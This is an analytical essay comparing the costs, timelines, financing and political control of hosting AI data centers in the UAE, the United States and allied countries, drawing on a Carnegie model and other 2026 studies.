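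OpenAI says it is making "good progress" in the UAE. It has scaled back other Stargate sites abroad and dropped the name from its newer projects. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is reportedly no longer called "Stargate" either.

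## Speed and cost compared across countries

Before the Iran war, the UAE was the most profitable of the ten data center locations that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared in their Carnegie report. The United States came second, followed by Finland, Canada and India. A typical data center in Finland or Canada would be worth more than an American one that opened a year late. The ranking mostly reflects how soon each country can get chips running. But it covers 100 MW sites with average waits, while overflow computing comes largely from companies that want larger sites or face longer waits.

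### How the Carnegie model works

Phillips-Robins and colleagues model the same 100 MW data center in each country. It holds Nvidia's GB200 chips and belongs to a hyperscaler that pays for it out of its own profits. Construction costs, electricity prices, taxes and opening dates vary by country, but revenue doesn't. Every site starts by renting out its chips at $10 an hour and keeps them busy 70 percent of the time.

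The researchers calculate a site's life cycle value by adding up twelve years of cash flows and a terminal value, which is what the site is still worth at the end. They discount everything at 6 percent a year after inflation, so a dollar that arrives next year counts as about 94 cents today.

The terminal value is eight times the site's average yearly earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. After twelve years of discounting, it adds about four years' earnings to the total. That seems generous, because this measure of earnings leaves out the cost of the new chips the site needs every four years. The researchers also advise caution about this value.

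Each time-to-power figure is the average of two cases, one where the developer waits for a grid connection and one where it runs small gas turbines on site until the connection arrives. The American figure of 24 months is the average of 30 months with the grid and 18 months with turbines.

| Country | Time to power | Rank by life cycle value |
|---|---|---|
| UAE (before the war) | 22 months | 1 |
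| United States | 24 months | 2 |
| Finland | Roughly 2 to 3 years | 3 |
| Canada | Roughly 2 to 3 years | 4 |
| India | 39 months with the grid alone | 5 |
| France | Roughly 2 to 3 years | 6 to 9 |
| Australia | Roughly 2 to 3 years | 6 to 9 |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 6 to 9 |
| South Korea | 40 months | 6 to 9 |
| Germany | 42 months | 10 |

The UAE's site is worth 3.5 percent more than the American one. Its two-month lead accounts for only about a third of that, since two months are worth roughly 1 percent at a 6 percent discount rate. The rest presumably comes from lower taxes or costs.

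### What a year's delay costs

The American site is worth about $10 billion over its life. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how much of that various setbacks would remove:

| Change at the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
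| Turbines at twice the price, for a site that uses them | $168 million |
| No immediate tax deduction for equipment | $61 million |

Discounting alone produces nearly the whole of the first figure. Suppose nothing about the project changes except that the $10 billion arrives a year later. At 6 percent, it is then worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06, or $9.434 billion, which is a loss of $566 million. The same calculation comes fairly close for other delays too:

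| Delay | Loss from discounting alone | Loss in the Carnegie model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $145 million | $178 million |
| 6 months | $287 million | $353 million |
| 1 year | $566 million | $543 million |
| 18 months | $837 million | $877 million |

The two columns differ partly because the model discounts in whole years. One extra month can push a chip purchase worth billions into the following year, which makes the delay look cheaper than it is.

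The main result doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. A toll road worth $10 billion would lose about as much if it opened a year late. An AI data center is unusual in how much it is worth compared with its electricity bill.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that delays hurt because money sits idle during construction and because a company that gets its computing sooner can develop better models and win more customers. The discounting calculation barely accounts for either effect, so it probably understates the loss for a company racing to train its next model. Borrowers may also lose more. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a year's delay to a $10 billion site would cost about $910 million.

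The loss from a year's delay could also be much smaller. A 5 percent rise in revenue increases the site's value by about 8.5 percent, so a fall of roughly 30 percent in revenue would halve that value. A year's delay would then cost about $280 million, but the electricity bill would stay the same, so doubling the price of power would cost more than opening a year late. The rule that speed comes first therefore holds only while AI computing stays about as profitable as it was in mid-2026.

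### How much cheap electricity is worth

A 100 MW data center that runs all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. If power costs 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour in a host country than in the United States, the owner saves about $26 million a year. Those savings would take almost 21 years to cover the $543 million cost of a one-year delay, well beyond the twelve years in the model.

At a 6 percent discount rate, the saving never covers the cost of the delay, because $26 million a year forever is worth only about $440 million today. A saving of 6 cents would cover that cost in a little under 17 years.

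The Carnegie figures lead to the same conclusion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American price at 7.5 cents, so a saving of 3 cents would cut it by 40 percent. That saving would be worth about $176 million over the life of the site, almost exactly what the owner would gain by opening three months sooner. A company with power available in Texas shouldn't wait an extra year for cheap hydropower in Quebec or Norway.

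Very high electricity prices can still matter a great deal. If doubling the American price removes $441 million, tripling it to roughly the British level should remove about $882 million, as much as an 18-month delay. The claim that time matters more than electricity is based on comparing a one-year delay with a doubling of the price, but some allies' prices are more than double the American price.

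Revenue may matter more than speed or cost. The assumption that sites earn the same in every country is doubtful. When the researchers checked what Amazon and Google charged for an older type of chip, prices in most of the ten countries fell within a 10 percent band, and South Korean prices were 23 percent higher. A 10 percent difference in revenue changes the value of a site by about 17 percent, nearly five times the UAE's lead over the United States. South Korea could plausibly move from the bottom half of the table to the top if its higher prices lasted. They may not last, because they are for inference rather than training, and new data centers would tend to lower them.

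### Waiting for the grid

Waits for a grid connection are the biggest cause of delay for most operators, and they vary enormously. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a global study of where to put new data centers, reports that data centers in Northern Virginia wait five to seven years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find similar waits for new power plants in much of the United States. Those waits affect data centers indirectly, because a region that can't connect new plants soon runs out of power for new customers.

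| Place | Who is waiting | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Power plants | 2 to 3 years |
| Rest of the United States | Power plants | 5 to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | Data centers | 5 to 7 years |
| Scotland | Data centers | About 3 years |
| Rest of the United Kingdom | Data centers | 5 years or more |
| Queensland, Australia | Data centers | More than 2 years |
| Norway | Data centers | New reservations paused until as late as August 2027 |
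| Denmark | Data centers | No room for new sites |

Texas is quicker because it lets a power plant connect before the surrounding lines are ready, then orders it to cut its output when they fill up. Most grids finish the lines first. Britain adopted a version of this approach in 2010 and shortened the average wait by five years. But unlike Texas, Britain has to pay plants that it tells to cut back, which costs customers at least £1 billion a year. Investment in new lines has also lagged.

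Allied governments could copy this, but legislation can't end the shortage of equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and customers, now take more than two years on average to reach buyers in North America, and sometimes five, up from about one before the pandemic. Data centers in Finland and Alberta need them as much as those in Ohio do.

### What on-site gas is worth

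On-site turbines let an American developer open about a year sooner than it could with the grid, which is worth roughly $540 million for a 100 MW site. The developer spends perhaps $190 million, plus maintenance, to gain that year. Doubling the turbine price removes $168 million of value, so the turbines must cost the owner about that much. Doubling the gas price removes only $20 million, because the site burns gas only until the grid connection arrives.

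The energy research firm Cleanview found that about 30 percent of planned American data centers are expected to use on-site power. Regulators can approve it quickly. Crusoe, the company that runs OpenAI's site in Abilene, applied to Texas regulators for a permit for ten gas turbines on 11 January 2025 and received it eleven days later.

The advantage of on-site power shrinks at larger sizes and over longer periods. On-site plants work well for a few hundred megawatts, but contractors have little experience powering a gigawatt this way. Buyers of turbines of about 50 MW or more wait two to three years or longer, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold its output through 2028. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, arrive in three to four months but cost significantly more. On-site power also costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power in most places,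 so owners generally want to switch to the grid when they can.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that American timelines would look more like Germany's without on-site power. If that's right, the American lead comes largely from gas and friendly state regulators. Alberta also has gas and friendly regulators. On-site gas is a less obvious fit for Finland, France and Australia, but half of the model's calculation assumes the same gas turbines in each of them. France mainly offers nuclear power from the grid, and Australia's government expects developers to pay for new clean generation. For a company that can't or won't burn gas in these countries, the grid wait alone is the better guide, and it is probably longer than the average in the table.

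### Two war scenarios for the UAE

The UAE's first place doesn't allow for the war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model two ways in which the fighting could affect it:

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Extra cost of everything except computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance per year, as a share of the capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

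After a long war, the UAE falls to sixth place, going from 3.5 percent above the United States to 7.8 percent below it. A year's delay accounts for about half of this drop of about 11 percentage points, and insurance and construction costs account for the rest.

The assumed insurance rates may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, or 5 percent. That is five times the rate they assume for a long war. On a 100 MW site that cost $5 billion to build, a 5 percent rate would come to $250 million a year, about a tenth of first-year revenue. Insurers probably wouldn't charge a wartime rate for twelve years, but a few years of it would do more damage than the delay.

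Neither scenario includes the revenue an owner would lose if Iran hit the site. A new 100 MW data center that was offline for six months would lose close to $1.2 billion, about the same as the total value lost in the long-war scenario. Amazon's services in the region were disrupted for more than six months.

Events so far don't match either scenario neatly. The first phase of Stargate UAE is about three months late, a shorter delay than in the short-war scenario, but the redesigned later phases will probably slip further.

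Even after a long war, the UAE would rank ahead of Germany and all but one of France, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom. Finland and Canada would rank above it, both in that case and after a much milder setback. If the war only delayed the UAE by 18 months, it would fall to fourth, behind the United States, Finland and Canada.

### What the averages hide

A 100 MW site is too small for frontier training, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the economics of a 1 GW site are similar, because chips, servers and most of the construction cost about the same per watt at any size. This is reasonable for costs but less convincing for time, because a city's grid may have a spare 100 MW within reach of an existing substation, whereas a gigawatt usually needs new high-voltage lines. Finland might therefore lose its third place if the comparison were for one 1 GW site rather than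 ten 100 MW sites.

The model also estimates only when operations start, then allows every country one year to fill the 100 MW. For its American sites, Epoch AI records the date a site starts operating separately from the date its total power reaches 1 GW. The gap between the two can matter more than the first date, because an early opening does little for a company with ten times as many chips as the first building can hold. A 720 MW data center in Northumberland, England, should begin operating in 2030 but won't be complete until 2036.

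The researchers have moderate to high confidence in their timelines for the United States and moderate to low confidence in those for every other country. The American estimate draws on Epoch AI's records of 20 projects, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months on the grid. The researchers added five months to each average because queues have grown and the records may favor unusually fast projects. In the other countries, a handful of projects can determine the estimate. India's grid estimate relies mainly on two data centers from one company, and the UAE's 22 months depends largely on Stargate UAE, which has yet to open.

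The starting point probably makes some of the allies look faster than they are. The clock starts when a project has its main permits and has settled how it will get power, or in practice when the developer announces it or begins construction. The researchers had a decent reason for leaving out the earlier steps, since developers often prepare several sites at once and an industry operator told the researchers that finding power delays projects more than permits do. But British Columbia's competition for power and the Ontario minister's review both come before the clock starts. Norway's pause isn't included because Finland is the only Nordic country in the model.

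Overflow projects are the ones that can't get power in the United States soon enough, so the typical American wait of 24 months doesn't apply to them. Large requests to connect to American grids take over 55 months to process. If a company facing that wait could open in Canada or Finland after 36 months, it would save 19 months, worth about $880 million for every 100 MW. Allied sites may therefore be a good choice for overflow even though the average American site is better. The company would first have to rule out on-site gas power, which can get a site open in 18 months.

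### A study that counts every idle chip

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that delay is far more expensive. The researchers, mostly engineers at Carnegie Mellon University and in Berkeley, compared four ways to power a data center in the continental United States: a grid connection, a permanent gas plant, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries.

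For each option, they calculated the cost of a kilowatt-hour and added the value of the computing the owner loses while waiting. They valued an hour on one Nvidia H100 chip at $2.40, the going rental price. For a site with 100,000 chips, a year's wait therefore costs 100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40, or $2.1 billion. The site needs power equipment for about 131 MW, so this comes to $1.6 billion per 100 MW, three times the Carnegie figure.

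The gap arises because the Carnegie calculation assumes that a delay postpones both a data center's revenue and its chip purchases, while Newkirk and colleagues count the whole rent as lost and subtract nothing for the postponed purchases. Their method suits a company whose chips are already in a warehouse. It overstates the loss for a company that can delay its order or run the chips elsewhere in the meantime. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so most companies can probably avoid part of the loss. But when power is scarce everywhere and chip deliveries follow a fixed schedule, the true cost is closer to the higher figure.

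This difference can reverse a decision. In West Texas, the cheaper solar design would supply power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 20 cents more than the American price in the Carnegie model. By Newkirk and colleagues' accounting, the extra cost over the life of the site would be about $1.8 billion, and less than a year of chip rent would cover it. By the Carnegie figures, the extra cost would lower the value of a 100 MW site by about $1.15 billion, and the site would have to open more than two years sooner to make up for it.

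Newkirk and colleagues conclude that solar with batteries is the best option in 85 percent of American locations, because developers can build it in 24 months. They assume a gas plant takes about four years and a grid connection takes two and a half to five. If a gas plant took three years, solar with batteries would still be best in about 55 percent of locations.

The result for solar is weaker than the one for speed. The four years apply to a permanent gas plant that powers the site alone, while the Carnegie team's 18 months apply to small turbines used until the site connects to the grid. A developer who can get those turbines would often have no reason to pay 27 cents for solar power. The cheaper solar design also runs the whole site on direct current, and manufacturers don't yet make all the equipment for that at scale. The conventional design costs 33 cents.

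The study doesn't cover other countries, but if American developers can open an off-grid solar site in two years, they have less reason to go to a country where the typical wait is two to three years. The study also finds that the cost of off-grid solar power depends more on the worst five cloudy days than on the year's total sunshine, which applies to sunny hosts such as Australia and the UAE too. A site in western Colorado gets almost the same annual sunlight as one in foggy northern California, but power costs 21 cents in Colorado and 61 cents in California.

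### A study that favors moving abroad

Qu, Shi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about location in their October 2026 study of where in the world companies should put the data centers they will need by 2030. They estimate construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and add data on power grids, gas pipelines, fiber, water and land. They then use a computer model to search for the cheapest arrangement, with a penalty for any data center left without power.

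If companies stay where they are and expand the local power supply, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data center capacity still has no power connection in 2030. If they can move, more than 95 percent of this delayed capacity gets power, construction costs fall by 44 to 47 percent, and energy costs fall by 17 to 20 percent. When demand grows slowly, Canada receives 46.7 percent of the relocated capacity, Norway receives 17.8 percent, and Sweden and Finland receive smaller shares.

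The percentage saved by moving is smaller once chips are included. Qu and colleagues count buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and on-site power plants, but not servers. In the slow-growth case, moving reduces these costs by 46 percent, from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt. An AI data center costs about $50 per watt in total, including about $35 for computing equipment. If chips cost the same everywhere, moving saves about 15 percent of the whole project's cost.

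That is still $810 million for a 100 MW site, more than the cost of a year's delay in the Carnegie model, so leaving out the chips can't be the only reason the studies' results differ. They also compare moving abroad with different American options. Qu and colleagues assume the company would build a permanent power supply on expensive land in a congested region. Phillips-Robins and colleagues let the developer choose a favorable state, run turbines for a year or so and then join the grid, which is much cheaper. Moving abroad saves a lot of money if the company would otherwise be stuck in Virginia with no grid connection, but much less if it can go to Texas.

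The studies also treat time differently. Qu and colleagues consider whether a site has power in 2030, but not whether it opened in 2027 or 2029. Waiting two extra years for cheap Canadian hydropower costs nothing in their calculation, but about $1.1 billion per 100 MW at the Carnegie discount rate.

The map of hosts includes power lines and planned upgrades but not the rules on who may use them, such as British Columbia's limit of 400 MW over two years or Norway's pause. It also shows France as the third-largest source of relocated computing, with 9.4 percent of the total, which is odd for a country with Europe's largest electricity surplus.

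The fast-growth results are the least favorable to the allied proposal. Canada's share of the relocated capacity drops to 29.3 percent as good sites run out. The Nordic countries fill up too, and the Middle East receives more than 40 percent of the capacity that leaves other parts of Europe. Qu and colleagues don't explicitly account for energy security or data security, so their results aren't evidence that the Gulf would be a safe choice. The results do suggest that Canada and the Nordic countries could absorb a modest overflow more easily than a large one.

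## Who would pay, and whether the money dictates the site

The largest American technology companies pay for much of their AI computing out of profits, so they can build in Finland or Alberta without money from Abu Dhabi. Gulf funds matter more to AI labs such as OpenAI, which spends far more than it earns, and to smaller cloud companies. But Gulf investors often pay for data centers outside the Gulf, including in the United States and France.

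### What a gigawatt costs

An AI data center costs roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, and most of the money goes on chips, servers and networking. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite two estimates of the share, about 70 percent from Epoch AI and about 80 percent from Bank of America. Bank of America expects it to reach 84 percent with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. For a $50 billion data center, those shares give:

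| Estimate | Computing equipment | Buildings, power and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $35 billion | $15 billion |
| Bank of America | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| Bank of America, Rubin chips | $42 billion | $8 billion |

Owners replace computing equipment every three to six years, while the building and its electrical systems last about 15 years. A bank can therefore give a borrower 15 years to pay off the building, but the chips have to earn back their cost much sooner.

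### How companies pay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in 2026. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, raised nearly $50 billion for a single AI fund that year, which would cover less than a month of that spending. Microsoft is therefore unlikely to build at a UAE site it has doubts about just because it needs the money.

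Hyperscalers borrow too. In October 2025 Meta moved its Hyperion campus in Louisiana into a $27 billion venture. Funds run by the American investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta rents the campus back. Pimco, an American bond manager, bought most of the debt, so the deal didn't depend on Gulf money either.

A developer without Meta's profits borrows against a lease. Suppose the buildings, power equipment and cooling for a gigawatt cost $15 billion, and the tenant brings its own chips. If the tenant signs a 15-year lease at $1.6 billion a year, a bank might lend the developer 80 percent of the cost, or $12 billion, at 7 percent interest. Repaying the loan over 15 years takes about $1.3 billion a year. Before taxes and running costs, that leaves nearly $300 million a year for the investors who supplied the other $3 billion.

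The bank mainly worries about whether the tenant can keep paying for 15 years, so a lease signed by Google is much more useful than one signed by a start-up. A Gulf fund can easily supply the $3 billion, but it can't supply the tenant, which was Winston Ma's concern about the Gulf projects.

Delay is especially hard on this kind of developer. If the site opens six months late with the whole loan outstanding, the interest comes to $420 million, or 14 percent of what the investors put in, before the tenant pays any rent. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that compounding interest can force the parties to renegotiate a deal or cause it to fail. A country with an unpredictable grid queue may therefore struggle to attract lenders as well as tenants.

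Labs raise much of their money by selling shares. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Much of that will presumably go to cloud companies and developers, whose lenders need to believe that OpenAI can pay. An Emirati fund that buys OpenAI shares may therefore be helping finance a data center in Texas.

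### Gulf stakes in the AI labs

*MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that MGX owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its founding partners are Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund with $385 billion, and G42, the company behind the Abu Dhabi campus. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42 and chairs MGX.

MGX first invested in OpenAI in 2024, in a round that raised $6.6 billion and valued the company at $157 billion (Arabian Business lists several other investors). It bought more shares in October 2025, but MENA TECH describes that deal as a secondary transaction, so the money went to existing shareholders who were selling and didn't help OpenAI pay for computing.

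Until recently the Gulf's share of OpenAI's funding was small. In January 2026 Sam Altman met state-backed Abu Dhabi funds about a round of at least $50 billion (Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round*, 2026). The round eventually reached $122 billion, but Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $110 billion of it (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Raises $122B in Funding Round, Valuation Hits $852B*). Amazon put in $50 billion (Bridge Middle East's *OpenAI Closes Historic $110 Billion Private Funding Round*). Abu Dhabi's MGX was one of five firms that led the last $10 billion or so (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive*, 2026). Even if MGX had supplied all of that $10 billion, its share of the round would have been about 8 percent.

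### OpenAI's autumn round and the fall in AI shares

Emirati investors became much more important to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. In September the company set out to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion, which some investors thought was too high. By late October it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Emirati investors were leading the round with the American investment firm Coatue.

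By 31 October OpenAI had secured $11 billion toward a reduced goal of $20 billion (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Has $11 Billion Secured* (2026)). A week later it had closed on the $11 billion, with SoftBank and MGX among the investors, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). The Emirati group expected to invest billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions (钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*).

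AI shares were falling at the time. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent as investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. OpenAI had already cut its price and secured the same $11 billion by then, so that day's fall can't explain its trouble, but investors had been losing enthusiasm for AI companies for about a month. Some were valuing Anthropic's planned stock market listing at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion.

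A weaker market makes Gulf money more valuable to a lab because the lab has fewer other potential funders. A weaker market should matter less to a hyperscaler that can keep spending its profits, although shareholders may press it to spend less.

Even so, the sums are small next to the cost of computing. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $11 billion would pay for about 220 MW, and is less than 2 percent of the $600 billion that OpenAI planned to spend. The company will have to get most of the rest from customers and lenders.

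### Whether Gulf investors insist on Gulf sites

Some evidence links the investment in OpenAI to computing in the Gulf. Dina reports that one person told CNBC OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE alongside the investment. In early November, OpenAI also signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

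The timing suggests that the investment and the computing deal are linked, but none of these reports describes the deal as a condition of the investment. Computing capacity "from the UAE" could also mean capacity that an Emirati company builds elsewhere. And OpenAI already had a project in Abu Dhabi. Its *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced the site, with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners, more than a year before the autumn round.

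MGX couldn't choose OpenAI's sites through its shareholder votes, because $10 billion would buy less than 1 percent of a company worth $1.25 trillion. Any real influence would come from OpenAI's hope that MGX will invest again.

Abu Dhabi's other investments suggest that its funds are willing to pay for data centers abroad. In January 2026, eWEEK's *OpenAI Pursues $50B Investment From Middle East* reported that they had invested $31 billion in French data centers and $40 billion in American ones over the previous year. Both figures probably overstate what the funds had spent. The French figure looks like the low end (€30 billion) of the UAE's pledge for the campus near Paris, where construction hadn't started. The American figure equals the price of Aligned Data Centers, which a group led by MGX agreed to buy in October 2025. MGX's partners paid part of that price, and buying an existing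 company doesn't by itself add capacity.

MGX has also joined BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia in a $30 billion data center venture and has considered a deal with the Singapore company DayOne.

The 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE goes further by linking the Abu Dhabi campus to investment in America. The U.S. Department of Commerce says G42 will lead a group that invests in AI infrastructure in the UAE, the United States and other countries. According to the White House, the UAE also promised to fund or build data centers in the United States as large and powerful as its own.

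Taken literally, the promise would require another 5 GW in the United States to match a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, at a cost of about $250 billion. But a minority stake in a data center that would have been built anyway might count, so the promise could add much less than that. It also does little about overflow, since a company that can't get a grid connection in Virginia won't get one any sooner if an Emirati fund owns some of its shares.

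In this agreement, Washington had chips that the UAE wanted and used them to attract Emirati money to American sites. Critics of the Gulf usually fear pressure in the opposite direction.

France couldn't offer chips, but it had nuclear power, and the UAE tied its pledge to a campus there. Canada or Finland could seek a similar deal, since the country that hosts a data center doesn't have to pay for it. But Gulf ownership would bring back some of the dependence that the allied proposal is meant to avoid.

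### What democratic funds could supply

Soliman (2025) argues in *From Crude to Compute* that the United States needs the Gulf's capital as well as its energy, and notes that the Gulf has four of the world's ten largest sovereign wealth funds. (The General Catalyst Institute, which is connected to a venture capital firm that invests in AI, supported his report.) The democracies have at least as much money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that Norway's fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund.

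They also cite the combined value of Europe's public companies, about €16 trillion. That figure is a weaker measure of what Europe could spend, because it is the price of shares people already own.

The difficulty is getting the money to serve a government's purpose:

| Investor | Approximate size | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Government Pension Fund Global, Norway | $2 trillion | Invest outside Norway, mostly in listed shares and bonds |
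| CPP Investments, Canada | Over C$700 billion | Maximize returns without undue risk of loss |
| La Caisse, Quebec | C$500 billion | Earn good returns and support Quebec's economy |
| Australian retirement funds, combined | Over A$4 trillion | Serve members' best financial interests |

Norway's oil fund can't pay for a data center in Norway, because the country keeps its oil money abroad to avoid overheating its economy. The fund also can't buy shares in a private company unless its board intends to list it on a stock exchange. OpenAI might now qualify, since it filed confidentially for a listing in June. But in September Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", and as long as OpenAI stays private, it will depend more on investors like MGX.

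Norwegians already pay indirectly for some of the American buildout. Their sovereign wealth fund owns a little over 1 percent of companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, so it owns the same share of the profits they spend on data centers. It has almost no say in where they build. The fund is also allowed to buy foreign buildings and renewable power projects directly, so it could in principle help pay for a data center or a wind farm in Finland.

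Pension funds in Canada and Australia have more freedom to buy data centers, and they have already invested in those of allied countries without a coalition to arrange it. In 2024 CPP Investments and the American firm Blackstone bought AirTrunk, an Australian data center company, in a deal that valued it at more than A$24 billion. The same year AustralianSuper agreed to invest $1.5 billion in DataBank, an American data center company.

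But those funds invested because they expected a good return. Their rules exist partly to stop politicians from spending people's pensions on favored projects. Australia's regulator tests many retirement products against a benchmark every year, and a product that fails twice in a row can't take new members. A government that asked such a fund to accept a lower return to keep AI computing out of the Gulf would be asking it to break the law. La Caisse has somewhat more room because part of its job is to support Quebec's economy, but that job doesn't include supporting an American company's overflow computing.

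The same rules allow pension funds to invest alongside Gulf funds. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, the investors included the Qatar Investment Authority and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Dina reports that global pension funds supplied part of MGX's $50 billion, so some of what people call Gulf money is the retirement savings of people outside the Gulf.

The cost of a data center is also a problem for any single fund. A complete 1 GW data center would take about a tenth of everything CPP Investments manages, which is far too much to put into one asset. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest pooled investment vehicles, which would spread the cost so that no country takes on too much risk.

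An overflow of 20 GW would cost about $1 trillion. If buildings and power equipment made up $300 billion of that, and developers borrowed 80 percent of the $300 billion, investors would need to provide $60 billion. That is a little more than MGX's fund, but only 3 percent of Norway's. Funds from democracies could plausibly provide it if their rules allowed and the projects had good tenants. The other $700 billion would be for computing equipment, and companies will have to pay for most of that out of what their customers spend on AI.

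Gulf funds can probably still move faster, because pension funds usually want a signed lease and a secure power supply before they invest. The Gulf funds' advantage is therefore greatest early in a project, when a developer needs money for land and transformers but has no tenant.

European public money has been slower still. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a €30 billion European AI program has only about €1 billion committed.

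### The case against subsidies

If pension funds can't accept lower returns for political reasons, governments could make up the difference with subsidies, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against it. Equipment costs about the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change where a company builds. A data center that gets power should also be profitable enough without a subsidy. They call money spent on cheaper electricity for data centers "likely to be money wasted".

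At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, covering half the electricity bill of a 1 GW campus would cost taxpayers about $330 million a year. Under the Carnegie model, that subsidy would be worth about $2.2 billion to the owner over the life of the site. Opening four months sooner would be worth roughly as much, and speeding up permits and grid studies would cost the government far less than the subsidy.

India has chosen a more expensive method, a 20-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators. This could save an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year early is worth, so a big enough subsidy can work. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it unwise to give up tax revenue for decades when AI may change the economy so much, and the host would lose one of the main benefits of having the data center.

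The argument is strongest for hyperscalers, because the model assumes an owner that pays out of its own profits. A small cloud company may have a good project and still fail to get a loan because banks don't trust its customers to pay. Canada's plan to guarantee payment for computing is meant to address that problem. A guarantee costs little while the customers pay. But if demand for AI collapsed, many of them could stop paying at once, and the government would have to cover the losses on all those sites. The autumn fall in AI shares makes that risk harder to dismiss.

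Phillips-Robins and colleagues would allow public money to ease equipment shortages. They suggest tax incentives, loan support or purchase agreements for makers of transformers, turbines and circuit breakers, provided that a lack of investment is what limits production.

A country with spare power may not need to offer companies money. If it can connect a data center a year sooner than Virginia can, it can ask the company to pay for new power plants, use clean energy or meet other conditions. The company could accept much of this because opening a year sooner is worth so much to it.

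## Who would control AI computing hosted by an ally

A host government could tax an American-owned data center, regulate it or cut off its power, but would struggle to use the chips for long without the owner's help. Supporters of the allied proposal think even this partial control is safer in Ottawa or Paris than in Abu Dhabi. Their argument has three premises:

1. Countries that host AI data centers gain influence over AI.
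2. That influence is safer with governments that answer to voters and courts.
3. The United States and its allies together have the sites, electricity and money to do the hosting.

The allies have the money, but most of their electricity is already used, so they can probably host only a modest overflow. The claims about influence and accountability are harder to test because no ally yet hosts enough American AI computing to have used it in a dispute.

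### What a host can do with someone else's chips

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government gains powers over a data center on its soil. It can make cloud companies work with local partners, keep certain data in the country and pay tax. It is also easier for the government to inspect and bargain, because a company that has spent billions on a building can't leave as readily as one that serves the country over the internet.

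One paper compares a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Even a share below 10 percent could give a host leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch the computers off. At the paper's estimate of nearly $200 million in monthly revenue per 100 MW, shutting down 5 GW would cost the owners almost $10 billion a month.

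The comparison with oil is loose, though. OPEC's members mostly own their oil and can sell it to another customer. Canada wouldn't own the chips on an American company's campus in Alberta, and shutting them down would cost it tax revenue and frighten other investors.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also admit that foreign ownership limits what a host can do. A data center that Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely foreign-operated, and Kenya doesn't automatically control the models that run there. The site depends on foreign suppliers for new chips and networking equipment. AI models need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a copy cut off from its developer soon falls behind. A host can therefore shut down the computing much more easily than take it over.

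American chips in Abu Dhabi are less dangerous than Aschenbrenner feared if hosts have little power over foreign-owned data centers. But if hosts have a lot of power, putting data centers in Canada and France would give it to those governments too. The allied proposal therefore works only if allies are much less likely than Gulf rulers to use that power in ways that hurt the United States.

### Whether elected governments are safer

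Phillips-Robins and colleagues give two main reasons to prefer democracies. One is that authoritarian rulers have always needed skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and armies, which may turn on them, but AI could reduce both needs and make surveillance cheaper. The other is the risk of accidents. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea, which they blame partly on officials who suppressed dissent and were reluctant to report bad news. They also quote the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks authoritarian regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions regarding powerful AI systems".

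These are good reasons to worry about authoritarian governments that develop or use powerful AI themselves. They apply less directly to a Gulf state that rents land and electricity to OpenAI, because an American company would still train and test the models.

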